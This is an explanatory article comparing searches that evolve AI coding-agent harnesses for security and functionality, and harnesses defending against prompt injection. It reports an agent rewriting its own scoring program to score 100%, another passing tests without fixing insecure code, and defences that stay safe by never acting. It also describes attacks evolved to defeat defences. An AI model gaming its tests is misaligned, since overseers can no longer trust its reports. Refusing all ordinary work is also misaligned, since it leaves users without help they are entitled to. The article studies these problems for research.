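Yu and colleagues ran an existing method, Meta-Harness, to optimize functionality alone, security alone, or both. The table shows how many percentage points the scores changed relative to the original harness on kinds of tasks that the search had not used.

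| Search and objective | SecRepoBench, functionality | SecRepoBench, security | BaxBench, functionality | BaxBench, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, functionality | 0.0 | −3.4 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security | −6.7 | +3.3 | −3.5 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | 0.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both | +3.3 | +20.0 | +7.2 | +10.7 |

In all four single-objective results, the other objective got worse. But each test set has about 30 tasks, so each loss amounts to one or two tasks. On the tasks used in the search, selecting for functionality slightly raised security.

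Yu and colleagues also report a harness that did well on the search tasks but solved only 35.0% of new tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original harness. They present this as further evidence of the problem. However, they say in one place that the run lacked feedback from the environment and in another that it rewrote the harness all at once, and either could explain the drop.

Functionality and security do not necessarily conflict. In a simpler version of the Harmony Harness search, one harness had both the best functionality and the best security on the search tasks, and Yu and colleagues observe that better harnesses often improve both. A separate security score can still be useful without a steep trade-off, because a search for functionality alone may leave flaws that ordinary tests miss.

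### Results on new tasks

The next table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved both correctly and securely. The "similar" tasks contain the same kinds of bugs as the search tasks in SecRepoBench, and the "new" tasks contain other kinds. DGM is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving agent. In this comparison, it merged the two objectives into one score. All figures are averages of three runs.

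| Method | SecRepoBench, search | SecRepoBench, similar | SecRepoBench, new | BaxBench, search | BaxBench, similar | BaxBench, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Meta-Harness, both objectives | 53.3 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 60.7 | 53.6 | 42.9 |
| DGM | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |

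On new kinds of SecRepoBench tasks, Harmony Harness gained 30 points, or about nine tasks out of 30. A score of 66.7% on so few tasks has a standard error of almost nine points, but the gain is too large and too consistent across the columns to be only noise. About half of Harmony Harness's security gain on the search tasks carried over to the new kinds. DGM gained 20 points in security on the SecRepoBench search tasks, but none of that gain carried over. Some of its harnesses had hard-coded assumptions about which bug they would encounter.

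Choosing a separate plan for each task contributed more to the gain than the rule for combining objectives. Adding per-task plans raised the average on similar and new tasks from 58.3% to 76.7%. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rule with a weighted sum and kept the rest, the score on the SecRepoBench search tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two tasks.

They also tried treating security as a constraint, so that a new harness only had to reach a minimum. That search ended with 60.0% security on the search tasks, compared with 56.7% for the original harness and 93.3% for the full method. Once a harness meets the minimum, a constraint doesn't reward further improvements in security.

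Part of the advantage may come from extra computation. On BaxBench, the evolved harness used about 63,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, compared with 32,000 for the original. Yu and colleagues do not test how well the original harness would perform with twice as many tokens, for example by making a second attempt. Architecture search has the same problem when the networks being compared differ in size.

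A third benchmark, CWEval, gives the strongest evidence that the changes transfer. Its 357 tasks require single functions instead of whole applications. The harness evolved on BaxBench solved 87.4% of them correctly and securely, compared with 73.1% for the same language model in a standard coding harness. Functionality fell by two points, while security rose by 15.5.

### Safe by doing nothing

An agent that never acts can't be made to do harm, but it is as useless as a classifier that gives every image the same label. This matters for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness against such attacks and compared it with existing defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 task-attack combinations.

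| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Tasks completed under attack (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MELON | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| AgentWatcher | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| ROPE | 18 | 166 | 24 |
| Evolved harness | 28 | 219 | 17 |

A search that counted only successful attacks would rank CaMeL above the evolved harness, even though CaMeL completed no tasks. These results come from Wang and colleagues' own reproductions with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and may understate how well the defences can work.

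Their search requires each harness to keep at least 80% of the initial harness's successes before it can produce children. This means completing at least 22 of the 60 ordinary tasks and 162 of the 560 under attack. The comparison is always with the initial harness, so small losses cannot build up over generations. In a further test, a user openly asks the agent to carry out the attacker's goals. This shows whether the harness blocks unauthorised instructions or has lost the ability to perform certain actions. The evolved harness completed 25 of these 28 requests, and the initial one completed all 28.

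Using the minimum still leaves a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of risks, evolution reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%. Progent, a hand-designed defence, had a higher rate of unsafe behaviour (74.6%) but kept helpfulness at 54.3%.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with MOAE, which searches for new working instructions for each task the agent gets. It makes seven complete attempts and scores each for task performance, quality of the steps taken and safety risk. The table compares different choices from the same attempts on travel-planning tasks. Higher task scores and lower risk scores are better.

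| Language model | Original agent, task / risk | Safest attempt, task / risk | Balanced choice, task / risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.497 / 0.129 | 0.585 / 0.400 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.650 / 0.063 | 0.844 / 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.631 / 0.275 | 0.538 / 0.022 | 0.726 / 0.179 |

The safest attempts had far lower risk than the others, but on two of the three models they did worse at the task than the original agent. The balanced choice was both safer and better at the task than the original, but it kept most of the original's risk.

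MOAE reports results on the same task it uses to choose among attempts, so those results don't show whether a set of instructions would work on other tasks. Its method is also hard to apply to actions that can't be undone. For example, an agent should not send seven versions of an email to find the safest one, so it would have to make the attempts in a simulation.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

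Wang and colleagues first evolved harnesses against the benchmark's fixed attacks, then evolved new attacks against the most successful harnesses. A new attack counted only if it achieved its goal and the agent still completed the user's task, which excluded attacks that merely broke the agent. They found 82 such attacks and used them as an additional test in a final round of harness evolution.

The search also accounts for measurement error when it chooses parents. For a harness with $s$ successes in $n$ cases, it draws a plausible success rate from the distribution

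$$\text{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1).$$

The search draws a rate for each objective, finds the Pareto front of the drawn values, and picks a parent from that front. With 27 successes in 60 cases, the drawn rate typically lies within about six points of 45%. A harness that scored well by luck therefore does not keep its advantage in every round, whereas a lucky candidate in MORAS could.

To measure the value of the adaptive attacks, Wang and colleagues continued the search from the same point with and without them. The search with adaptive attacks found four sufficiently useful harnesses that allowed at most 32 successful attacks out of 560, while the search without them found one. Among harnesses at least as useful as the selected winner, the fewest successful attacks were 17 with the adaptive attacks and 146 without them. This second comparison is less fair because the winner came from the search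 with adaptive attacks, so at least one harness from that search was certain to qualify.

When Wang and colleagues used the same number of simpler attacks generated by fixed rules, the search again reduced the success rate to 3.0%, though the resulting harness completed fewer tasks.

The evolved harnesses still have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues moved one to another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, without further changes. Only 5 of the 560 original attacks succeeded, but 15 of the 82 adaptive ones (18%) did. With the initial harness, 58 of the 82 succeeded. Only three succeeded against ROPE, though it completed fewer tasks and the attacks had not been adapted to it.

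Even the 18% may underestimate what an attacker could achieve. The adaptive attacks had already guided the harness search, and Wang and colleagues ran only one round, without evolving new attacks against the final harness. Their main benchmark results also use the same tasks as the search, so switching to another language model tests whether the defence depends on the model, not whether it works on new tasks.

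### An agent can interfere with its own test

A neural network can exploit a weak attack but cannot rewrite the program that measures its accuracy, whereas an agent that edits code may be able to. When Yu and colleagues deliberately removed the protections around their scoring program, the agent changed the program and received 100% on every measure.

Protecting the program is not enough. Another run kept the protections but gave the editing model the grader's raw error messages and accepted any harness whose functionality did not fall. Scores in the search were again 100% for functionality, security and both together, but the code was not secure. The agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem, which only tests outside the search or an inspection of the code could reveal.

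Editing the harness can also remove safety rules it contains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore keeps its safeguards where the agent cannot change them. It runs candidates in isolated environments, limits network access, accepts edits only to the harness and scans the agent's actions for attempts to cheat. It also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

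### How agent search differs from architecture search

The table compares the main approaches. Each has its own version of the constant classifier and its own test of whether a gain holds outside the search.

| Search | Candidate | What judges safety | How a useless candidate can look safe | Test beyond the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Structure of a network | Attacks and correct labels | Same answer for every image | Stronger attacks, such as AutoAttack |
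| EvoPref | Adapter for a language model | Llama Guard | Refusing every request | New harmful prompts |
| Harmony Harness | Code around a language model | Running an exploit | Writing code that does nothing | New tasks and benchmarks |
| MOAE | Instructions for one task | Whether untrusted text influenced the agent | Avoiding outside information | None, since it searches on each task |
| Evolution Under Fire | Code around a language model | Whether the attacker's goal was achieved | Never taking action | Same tasks with another language model |

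Agent harnesses are also harder than networks to compare without running them. In architecture search, a small model can learn to predict a network's accuracy from its structure. Yu and colleagues compared pairs of evolved harnesses and found a correlation of only 0.03 between how much their code differed and how much their scores differed. A short edit to a prompt can change an agent's behaviour more than a long rewrite does. Until someone finds a better predictor, a search has to run each new harness on real tasks, which limits how many candidates it can try and how reliably it can score them.
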